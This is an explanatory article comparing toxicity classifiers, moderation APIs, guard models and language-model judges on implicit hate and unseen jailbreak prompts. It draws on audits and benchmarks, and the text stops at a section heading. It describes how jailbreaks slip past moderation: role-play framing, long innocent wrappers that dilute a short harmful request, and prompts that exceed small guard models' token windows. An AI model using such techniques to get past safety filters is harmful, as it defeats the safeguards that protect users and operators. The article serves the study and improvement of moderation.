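# Detecting implicit harm and unseen jailbreak prompts: specialised moderation systems and language-model judges compared

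## What are toxicity classifiers, guard models and language-model judges?

Automated content moderation means using software to screen text before people see it, or soon after. Newspapers and forums run it on readers' comments, and companies that offer chatbots run it on both what users type and what the chatbot writes back. The software comes in four kinds, which arrived roughly in this order: toxicity classifiers, moderation APIs, guard models and judges. The first three are trained for moderation and are together called specialised systems. A judge is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, that has not been trained for moderation but is asked in a prompt whether a text is harmful.

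### From comment scores to prompted verdicts

A toxicity classifier is a small model that scores a comment for each kind of abusive language it covers. It is trained on comments that people have labelled by hand. In an early example, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), crowd workers labelled more than 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia for personal attacks, and a classifier then labelled 63 million more. This work was part of a collaboration between Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, which also led to Perspective API, launched by Jigsaw in 2017.

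*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw later built for the service. It has about 102 million parameters. Jigsaw first trained it to restore missing stretches of text, half from web pages and half from a private collection of some 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records, heavily skewed towards English, that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The model outputs a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for subtypes such as threats.

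Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, explains the score as similarity to comments that people have called toxic. A comment at 0.8 is therefore not twice as toxic as one at 0.4, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, add that the score does not track agreement among annotators either. Anyone using the score to label comments has to choose a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Researchers have used 0.7, often without reporting it. A site can change the system's behaviour by moving the threshold, but deeper changes require retraining, which only Jigsaw can do. Hartmann and colleagues report that after unannounced retraining, researchers rescored one widely used test set with a later version of Perspective, and the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

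Perspective is also a moderation API, meaning a moderation model that its owner runs and offers as an online service. The other well-known one is OpenAI's moderation endpoint. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, it takes text or an image and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. A moderation API need not run on a small classifier, and OpenAI's current model is based on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions training data from de-identified real use, expert labels, synthetic examples and active learning, a method that chooses which examples to label next by how much the model is likely to learn from them. Customers cannot edit the categories, but they can set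 their own thresholds on the scores. OpenAI warns that these thresholds may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trace the approach to the first Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned on six categories of harm. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and eight billion parameters, nearly eighty times as many parameters as Perspective's classifier. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that the text violates. An operator who prefers a score can set a threshold on the probability of the first word. Meta trained the model on conversations between people and chatbots, some of them synthetic, and added harmless prompts that language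 models tend to refuse, to reduce false alarms.

Besides adjusting thresholds or retraining, users can change a guard model's behaviour by editing the list of harm categories it recognises, which sits in the prompt next to the conversation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template for Llama Guard 2 in which this list can be customised. The effect of a new list is uncertain because the model was trained on the old one. Stepanov and Smechov treat changing the list, or taxonomy, as a task for either prompt engineering or new fine-tuning.

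A language-model judge is an off-the-shelf model that moderates text by following a prompt, without further training. In *JudgeRail*, an anonymous submission to the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, the prompt tells the model to act as a judge who must presume innocence. It includes a numbered list of categories, copied from one of the specialised systems, and a few examples of harmless texts that models had wrongly flagged. The model responds with the number of a category or of "not harmful". Editing a sentence of the prompt changes the policy from the next request on, which is convenient but makes results hard to reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues want anyone who uses a language model this way to disclose its prompt and settings.

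### What each system has a category for

We can only expect a specialised system to find the kinds of content its taxonomy covers, and the three best-known taxonomies differ a lot. The Perspective row below follows Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

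| System | Categories | Where a request for dangerous help would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit | Nowhere |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Harassment, harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening, illicit, illicit/violent, self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, sexual, sexual/minors, violence, violence/graphic | Illicit, illicit/violent, self-harm/instructions |
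| Llama Guard 3 | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, code interpreter abuse | Mainly the crime, weapons and self-harm categories |

Perspective has no category for a polite question about how to shoplift. OpenAI uses "how to shoplift" as its example of the illicit category, and Llama Guard 3 lists theft under non-violent crimes. OpenAI's coverage is fairly recent. *JudgeRail* gives an older list of 11 categories for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, without the two illicit ones, so a published result for "OpenAI's moderation API" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers called.

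Conversely, Llama Guard 3 has no category for plain rudeness or swearing, whereas calling a fellow commenter an idiot is an insult under Perspective's categories and could count as harassment under OpenAI's. When a system passes a text that its taxonomy doesn't cover, the result is very little evidence of how well the system detects the harms it does cover. Meta acknowledges in its model card that each model should do better on test data whose policy matches its own.

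None of the three taxonomies has a category for attempts to trick a chatbot, so these systems flag a disguised request only if they detect the harm it conceals. Some newer guard models label the attempt itself. Stepanov and Smechov's Opir family, for example, has separate labels for obfuscation and several other kinds of attack.

### Unstated meanings and disguised requests

Implicit harm is harmful meaning that a text conveys through implication, stereotype, code or context, without a slur, a threat or a swear word. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety testing, includes euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and anything that depends on the reader's knowledge of the world among the ways to convey it. A mild example is "They've put a woman in charge of the garage, so allow an extra week for repairs." Each word is harmless on its own, but "so" implies that repairs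 will take longer because a woman is in charge, and a reader needs to know the stereotype to recognise the insult.

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. For example, a user who wants shoplifting tips and expects a refusal might ask for a scene from a play in which an old thief trains an apprentice. Like the garage remark, this prompt may contain no abusive language, which is probably why people confuse jailbreaks with implicit harm. But the garage remark isn't a request. It is harmful because it conveys a belief without stating it, and knowledge of prejudice helps in recognising that belief. That knowledge doesn't help with the play, because the harm lies in the answer the prompt is meant to obtain, and detecting it requires judging what a reader could do with the finished scene.

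Jailbreaking also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in third-party material, such as a web page or an email, that the model later reads. Stepanov and Smechov treat the two as separate families of attack.

### Statements, prompts and responses

Papers on moderation often report a single figure for "harmful text" when they have tested one of three tasks. The first is to judge whether the words themselves in a statement, such as a forum comment, demean or threaten anybody. The second is to judge a user's prompt by the help the user wants. The third is to judge whether a model's response gives that help.

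A harmful prompt can get a harmless response, as when a user asks how to pick pockets and the chatbot declines. According to OpenAI's guide, a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Test sets also differ in the kind of text they cover. Of those that Liu and colleagues survey, ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, while ToxicChat consists of real users' queries to chatbots, so a system's score on ToxiGen is weak evidence of how it will do on ToxicChat. A 2026 comparison of guard models by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, accordingly uses separate tests for harm in prompts, harm in responses, and refusals.

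The wording of the taxonomies also makes it unclear whether their categories describe prompts or responses. Llama Guard 3's definitions all begin with "Responses that", though Meta offers the model for prompts as well. OpenAI defines its illicit category as content that *gives* advice on illicit acts, which describes an answer, but its example reads like a question.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a system screens 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

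| | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Passed as safe | 20 | 855 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the system passes as safe, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Papers usually call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system catches, here 80%, and always equals 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.71.

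Precision, unlike the two error rates, depends on how common harm is. If the same 100 harmful texts are mixed with 9,900 harmless ones and both error rates stay the same, the system still catches 80 but now raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops to 14%. A moderator on a mostly civil forum would find about six in seven flags wrong, even though the system looked decent in the test.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the system labels correctly, is 93.5% in the table, but a system that never flagged anything would get 90%. Accuracy is even more misleading on a set of only harmful texts, where it favours systems that flag too much. AdvBench, a popular test set, consists of 520 harmful instructions and no harmless ones. False alarms cannot occur, so accuracy is the same as recall, and a program that flagged every text would score 100%, higher than the 0.979 that *JudgeRail* reports for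 Llama Guard 3. F1 has the same problem, because every flag is correct when the set contains no harmless texts, which makes precision perfect too.

A system that flags everything can also score well on a mixed test set if most of the texts are harmful. HateCheck, as *JudgeRail* uses it, has 2,563 harmful statements and 1,165 normal ones. Flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.81, about the same as the 0.812 that *JudgeRail* reports for one established toxicity classifier. Reports of F1 should therefore include the make-up of the test set, and preferably the false-alarm rate.

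In Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, the guard model reached an F1 of 0.939 on English responses with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.805 with 15.2%. The test was Meta's own and was labelled under the taxonomy Llama Guard 3 was trained on, which favours Llama Guard 3, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Llama Guard 3's miss rate also depended on whether it was classifying prompts or responses. In languages other than English, it missed about 10% of harmful prompts but nearly 20% of harmful responses.

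### What is still in service at the end of 2026

Perspective API is still running in December 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and will not directly help users migrate. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* puts Perspective's use at almost two billion times a day, by more than 1,000 partners since the launch. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which preserves a baseline for old comparisons, but after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text with it.

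OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still available and free. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the older text-only moderation models were shut down on 27 October 2025, so researchers can no longer rerun experiments on them either. Llama Guard 3 is less exposed to this problem because anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the model and keep a copy. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, handles images as well as text, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offers it as a trial service. Google still offers text moderation through a separate service, documented in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, with several categories similar to Perspective's, including toxic, insult and profanity.

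Some of Perspective's users are moving to language-model judges. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, someone who had read Perspective's shutdown notice asked whether to switch to general language models and was told yes.

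## Why do toxicity classifiers and moderation APIs miss implicit harm?

Toxicity classifiers and moderation APIs miss a lot of implicit harm even when it falls within their categories. According to the definitions collected in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), Perspective's identity-attack score covers negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity, so a comment can qualify without containing a slur. The four main causes are that the training data contain too much explicit abuse, the systems learn to rely on slurs and the names of minorities, they score a text without information about who wrote it or what it replies to, and operators set thresholds high to avoid false alarms. The problem extends beyond forums. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) showed that language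 models could write implicitly toxic replies that toxicity classifiers often passed.

### How much five commercial APIs miss

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five moderation APIs with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Two of their four test sets, Civil Comments (long reader comments) and HateXplain (short posts), contain mostly explicit hate. The other two focus on implicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real social media posts, and ToxiGen contains statements about minorities written by the language model GPT-3. Roughly half of the texts in each set were hateful. The table gives the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second, in per cent.

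| API | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 / 7.2 | 25.1 / 12.9 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 20.0 / 44.2 |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5 / 39.1 | 22.4 / 50.3 | 1.8 / 58.4 | 4.0 / 76.8 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 / 16.4 | 42.0 / 32.0 | 28.1 / 20.4 | 10.3 / 61.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 33.2 / 5.6 | 53.4 / 9.0 | 25.6 / 17.1 | 8.9 / 41.1 |
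| Perspective API | 75.4 / 1.2 | 55.0 / 21.8 | 20.9 / 3.3 | 20.6 / 42.3 |

Every API had a higher miss rate on both implicit sets, ToxiGen and SBIC, than on either explicit set, Civil Comments or HateXplain. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably an error, because the audit's accuracy figure for the same test, 70.3%, implies a miss rate of about 54%. With that correction, the five APIs missed an average of 56% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and 40% in SBIC, compared with 17% in Civil Comments and 13% in HateXplain.

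Google's API flagged more than a third of the harmless texts in every set, and more than three quarters in HateXplain, so its low miss rates don't mean that it's better at recognising implicit hate. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hate.

There are reasons to discount these numbers a little. Hartmann and colleagues reread about 2,000 of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain and judged that 7% to 12% of each API's supposed misses weren't hateful. ToxiGen's makers also chose some of its statements because they could fool a classifier, although SBIC, which wasn't selected this way, shows the same pattern. The audit is also two years old and predates OpenAI's current moderation model.

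### Training data collected by keyword

Researchers who need examples of abuse often search social media for abusive words. Implicit abuse lacks such words, so it is scarce in the resulting data. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared ten older datasets. In the largest, a set of 80,000 tweets, only 26% of the texts contained no words from a list of profanities. In another popular Twitter dataset, the figure was 30%.

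This evidence has limits. In the other eight datasets, more than 70% of the texts contained no profanity, and the percentages cover harmless texts as well as hateful ones, so they don't measure how much of the hate was implicit. When Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial systems, only Jigsaw had said much about its training data, so the claim that the other APIs learned mainly from explicit abuse is inferred from their errors.

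Datasets can also lack variety. Hartmann and colleagues cite an analysis of one Twitter dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to recognise those two authors' writing styles.

### Slurs and identity words as shortcuts

A classifier learns the features that best predict the labels in its training data, which may not be the features that make a text harmful. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a count in which more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people in SBIC appear in toxic posts. A classifier trained on SBIC could treat every mention of Jewish people as toxic and be right more than 93% of the time. That rule fails on ordinary text, where most mentions of Jewish people are harmless.

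A system that has learned to look for slurs and certain identity words can also miss polite statements that exclude people, because those statements contain few of the words it looks for. An example is "Disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which is the kind of statement that ToxiGen covers.

Imagine a very simple classifier that starts from −2.5, adds a weight for each word, and converts the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*t*). The weights here are invented:

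| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| disabled | +1.0 |
| not | +0.2 |
| children | −0.3 |
| public | −0.4 |
| schools | −0.5 |
| gay | +3.5 |
| all other words | 0 |

The weights in the sentence cancel out, so the total stays at −2.5. The score is 0.08, and the classifier misses the harm. Removing "not" reverses the demand but only lowers the score to 0.06, so the classifier hardly distinguishes between shutting disabled children out and letting them in. The same weights give "My brother is gay" a total of +1.0 and a score of 0.73, which is a false alarm at the threshold of 0.7 that researchers have often used with Perspective.

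A human reader instead works out what the sentence implies. "Should not be allowed" proposes a ban, and the only reason given is the children's disability. The reader also knows that public schools are meant for everyone, so a child barred from them loses something other children can count on. The reader concludes that the writer thinks disabled children have less of a right to an education, or that other children need protecting from them. This meaning doesn't come from any single word or from the grammar, since "Phones should not be allowed in public schools" has the same grammar and doesn't demean anyone.

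Annotators in the ToxiGen project rated two statements very differently, although neither contains an insult. On a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (very offensive), they gave 1.0 to a statement that mentally disabled people should be able to live in their communities rather than in institutions, and at least 4.0 to a statement that an article on LGBTQ+ issues had no need to mention trans people.

Research on disability has found both errors. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared ratings by disabled people with scores from Perspective, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service. All three services rated implicitly ableist comments as much less toxic than disabled people did, with effect sizes between 0.76 and 0.97 on a scale with a maximum of 1. General-purpose language models also did poorly on the implicit comments. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment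 Analysis* (2021) reports false alarms from two toxicity models, which gave sentences mentioning disability in a social setting significantly higher scores than other sentences. The word "autistic" scored especially high. One of the two models was a version intended to be more sensitive to context, but it did no better.

Real classifiers are neural networks that use word order and combinations rather than simply adding up weights. But two further experiments by Hartmann and colleagues suggest that commercial APIs have a similar weakness.

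In the first, they swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences, such as "gay" for "straight", and compared the scores. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every API and in every sample. "Gay" had a much larger effect than the group's other terms, raising the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score relative to "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that hate against Latino and Asian people is too rare in the training data, which would also explain why some APIs miss more of it. OpenAI's scores changed least overall.

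The second experiment estimated how much each word contributed to an API's score by hiding words in texts the API had misclassified. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made hateful texts more likely to pass. A stereotype phrased as a compliment may therefore go undetected because of its positive words.

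Moderation APIs can perform very badly on text about particular groups. Google's API flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 test statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The APIs detected hate against women most easily. Hartmann and colleagues found high miss rates for hate against disabled people on most APIs, and for hate against Asian and Latino people, especially on Microsoft's.

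### No speaker, no conversation, little world knowledge

Some texts can't be judged from their words alone. A gay man may call himself a slur that would be an attack if a stranger used it. Someone who quotes a racist remark to condemn it repeats most of its words. The APIs in the audit received the text, and sometimes its language, but not the author's identity or the comment it replied to. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms that Hartmann and colleagues examined, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%.

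Lack of context also causes misses. Writers can refer to a group by an unfamiliar nickname or a roundabout description, and a system that doesn't recognise the reference can't identify the target. This explained 8% to 15% of the misses, depending on the API. Whether a reply is hateful can also depend on the post above it, as when "Yes, and we all know what they're like" appears under a post about refugees.

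Annotators often lack the same knowledge. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe a cheerful message thanking a group called MGTOW. Annotators marked the message as non-toxic, probably because they didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynistic movement. A classifier trained on that label would learn their mistake. Even the two researchers who reread errors for the audit were unsure about 9% to 18% of them, sometimes because they needed more context. More context would help, but no system can determine a speaker's identity from a single anonymous sentence.

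### Thresholds that keep false alarms down

A system can score an implicitly hateful text higher than harmless texts and still let it through because the score is below the threshold. AUC can help detect this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 50%. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements but had an AUC of 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them.

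Lowering the threshold wouldn't work equally well everywhere. Perspective's AUC on SBIC was 74%, and the Google and Microsoft APIs had AUCs between 65% and 68% on both implicit sets. When hateful and harmless texts get such similar scores, any threshold low enough to catch most of the hate will also flag many harmless texts. Perspective reached 97% on Civil Comments, in line with the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw, its developer, reports from its own tests. Jigsaw also published Civil Comments, so the dataset is probably similar to the data in those tests.

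Operators have good reasons to keep thresholds high, since wrong flags can easily outnumber right ones on a mostly civil forum. A low threshold may also do the most harm to the users the system is supposed to protect, because identity words raise the scores of harmless comments by and about minorities. Hartmann and colleagues criticise most providers, with the main exception of Perspective, for giving customers little guidance on where to set the threshold.

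### The 2026 re-run of HateBench

Newer systems and newer texts haven't removed these problems. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated HateBench, a 2025 study that tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. HateBench covers both explicit and implicit hate, so it is less direct evidence about implicit harm than ToxiGen. On the original human-labelled test set, OpenAI's current moderation model and its predecessor both had an F1 of 0.838. Perspective had 0.819, and the best detector, an open model called TweetHate, had 0.844.

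Becker and colleagues also generated 16,524 new texts about 34 identity groups with nine language models. After they removed refusals and other irrelevant answers, 10,953 remained. That was too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini for nearly all the labels. In a sample of 900, its labels agreed with human ones 87.6% of the time. It marked 58 harmless texts as hateful and 19 hateful ones as harmless, so its labels favour detectors that flag too much. OpenAI's moderation model came first on the new set, but Becker and colleagues warn that labelling with an OpenAI model may have helped it. The GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS models produced no hateful texts, so the new set provides little evidence about hate written by more advanced models.

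The detectors did much worse on human-written comments, where OpenAI's current model dropped to an F1 of 0.520 and Perspective to 0.484. They also did worse on text by GPT-4 than on text by GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 was 0.613 on GPT-4's text and 0.933 on GPT-3.5's. Most of this gap could come from the make-up of the data rather than from GPT-4 writing subtler hate. In the original set, about 30% of GPT-4's texts were hateful, against 72% of GPT-3.5's, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.46 on GPT-4's texts and 0.84 on GPT-3.5's. The make-up of the data may also explain part of the drop on human-written comments.

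The re-run also produced an example of an identity shortcut. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags were right. The detectors flagged one harmless text that began "Gay people are awesome". The original study did not have this problem. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to their thresholds, which they chose to maximise F1 across the whole dataset. A threshold chosen this way can perform badly for one group even if it works well on average.

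### Does more training data fix the problem?

If classifiers miss implicit harm because their training data has too few examples of it, adding more should help. Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen for this purpose. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half the statements are toxic, so a group's name no longer predicts the label, and 98% contain no profanity. The researchers fine-tuned two toxicity classifiers on ToxiGen and measured AUC on it and on three datasets built largely from human-written text.

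| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The extra data helped on every test, but far more on ToxiGen than elsewhere. The classifiers apparently learned more about how GPT-3 writes toxic statements than about implicit hate in general. Some of the training labels were also wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write, but annotators who checked a large sample judged only about 58% to 67% of the statements labelled toxic to be toxic.

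Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 language model on a similar amount of human-labelled data, about 237,000 examples from ten datasets including SBIC and HateXplain. The resulting guard model, SafePhi, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts) of 0.89 on held-out texts from the same datasets. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74, but neither had the advantage of training on those datasets.

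SafePhi's weak results came mainly from TweetEval, a collection of tests made from tweets, and from two other outside datasets, OLID and OffensiveLang:

| Test (macro F1) | SafePhi | OpenAI | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from SafePhi's sources | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| HateCheck | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| TweetEval, offensive language | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
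| TweetEval, sentiment | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| OLID | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| OffensiveLang | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The sentiment result deserves little weight, since a tweet can be negative without being harmful. The OLID result doesn't independently confirm TweetEval's offensive-language result, because TweetEval takes that test from OLID. The most relevant result is on OffensiveLang, a dataset of implicitly offensive text, where all three systems scored 0.56. That is not far above the 0.5 that random guessing would give on a balanced set. SafePhi's extra training gave it no advantage on the kind of text that the other systems miss.

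SafePhi's training data may help explain this. Nearly 60% of the harmful examples came from two of the ten datasets, one a collection of slurs and the other a collection of tweets found with a hate speech lexicon. The slur collection supplied more than 35,000 examples labelled unsafe and only 654 labelled safe. The examples labelled unsafe included slurs used in a non-derogatory way and words that also have an innocent meaning. SafePhi had more training data than many earlier classifiers, but much of it still trained the model to associate particular words with harm.

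*A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) introduces the group's next dataset, GuardEval, which is broader. It combines about 132,000 prompts and 47,000 responses from 13 sources, and covers conversations with chatbots, social norms, medical safety and jailbreak prompts as well as hate speech. The researchers limited how much each large source could contribute, and used the data to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 into a guard model called GGuard.

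GGuard did better than SafePhi outside its own data. It scored 0.72 on TweetEval, where OpenAI's model scored 0.65 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.66, and 0.72 on OLID, about level with OpenAI's 0.73. GGuard's broader training data may explain this, but it also has a different base model. One of its training sources merges dozens of older hate speech datasets, so TweetEval and OLID may be closer to its training data than they appear. The paper gives no result for OffensiveLang, which would have shown whether GGuard handles implicit offence better.

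GuardEval's abstract reports a macro F1 of 0.832 for GGuard on the paper's own test, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard. The detailed results give a macro F1 of 0.776 for prompts, and an F1 of 0.828 for the harmful class alone, so the 0.832 probably isn't a macro average. GGuard also missed 54% of harmful chatbot responses. The test may contain too few hard cases. When sources disagreed about a label or a text was highly ambiguous, as with subtle bias, the researchers consulted OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard, and dropped texts that still had no majority label.

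Broader data did not remove the identity shortcut either. GGuard's false-alarm rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for texts about Black or Muslim people than for texts about nonbinary people, the comparison group. Miss rates differed much less, by under 12 points on average. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. At 0.30, GGuard missed 10% of harmful prompts and flagged 31% of harmless ones, while at 0.95 it missed 35% and flagged 8%.

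## Why do specialised systems miss jailbreak prompts they have not seen?

Specialised systems miss unseen jailbreak prompts for four main reasons. A system's taxonomy may have no category for the request. The system may have been trained on forum comments but used to classify chats. A long, innocent framing can obscure a short harmful request. Or the system may have learned to recognise the form of known jailbreak prompts instead of the requests they contain.

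A lack of categories for dangerous requests and training on comments rather than chats mostly affect toxicity classifiers and older moderation APIs. Guard models have those categories and are trained on chats, so when they miss a new jailbreak, it is more often because it doesn't look like the ones they were trained on. A long framing around a harmful request can mislead any system, especially small ones that process only a few hundred words at a time.

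### Requests with no category

Perspective has no category for requests for dangerous help, disguised or not. The same problem limited OpenAI's moderation endpoint in an early study. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They combined 55 of them with 390 questions in areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and GPT-3.5 gave the forbidden answer in 68.5% of attempts. They then measured how much three moderation tools lowered that rate.

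| Tool | Text it checked | Average reduction (points) | Reduction for the most effective prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Response | 9.1 | 43.1 |
| OpenChatKit's guard model | Question and response | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| NeMo-Guardrails | Question | 1.9 | 2.4 |

NeMo-Guardrails is a language-model judge rather than a specialised system, because it used GPT-3.5 to reach its verdicts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checked only the responses, where the harmful content is explicit, yet it lowered the jailbreak success rate by just 4.9 points each for malware and fraud, compared with 19.2 for physical harm and 14.8 for hate speech. This pattern is consistent with the endpoint's taxonomy at the time, which covered violence and hate but not illicit advice.

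Missing categories don't fully explain the results, because the endpoint also cut success by 8.8 points for legal opinions, another area for which it had no category. Some of the jailbreak prompts produced responses full of profanity, and there it was probably flagging the swearing. OpenAI has since added its illicit categories, so missing categories should matter less for its current model.

### Forum comments and chats

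People on forums mostly state opinions, while people using chatbots ask questions and give instructions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested how this difference affects systems trained on older data. They gathered 10,166 prompts that users had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7% were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreak prompts. The researchers also trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and compared the resulting classifiers.

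| System | Toxic prompts caught | Jailbreak prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 11.7% | 10.5% | 84.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 37.2% | 5.1% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 83.5% | 75.9% |

The comparison between the two RoBERTa classifiers is the most informative because they differ only in their training text. Training on chats raised the share of jailbreak prompts caught from 5.1% to 83.5%. Some of that gain may not last, because Lin and colleagues split one collection in half for training and testing, and the classifier may have recognised jailbreak templates that were going around in the two weeks the collection covers. The test half also had only about 90 jailbreak prompts, so Perspective's 1.2% means it caught a single prompt.

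A classifier trained only on ToxiGen caught 80.0% of the jailbreak prompts, but only 20.4% of its flags were correct, so it was flagging many prompts of all kinds. Its high detection rate is therefore weak evidence against the explanation.

### Short requests in long prompts

The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the average for ordinary prompts from the same sources. A 25-word request inside a 500-word story makes up only about 5% of the text, so a system that scores the text as a whole may give it a harm score below the threshold.

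Some small guard models can't read a long jailbreak prompt in one go. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models often read at most 512 tokens at a time, while the chatbots they protect read far more. It cites an experiment in which Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small model trained to recognise attacks on chatbots, missed every attack in a class that exploited this difference.

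Splitting long prompts into segments doesn't fully solve the problem. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta's Prompt Guard and used the highest score from any segment. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, Prompt Guard still missed 13.1% of jailbreak prompts.

There is less evidence for dilution than for the other causes. Shen and colleagues found almost no relation between a jailbreak prompt's length and its success, but they measured whether chatbots answered, not whether moderation systems flagged the prompts. Neither group isolated the effect by keeping the request fixed and lengthening only the framing.

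### The look of known jailbreaks

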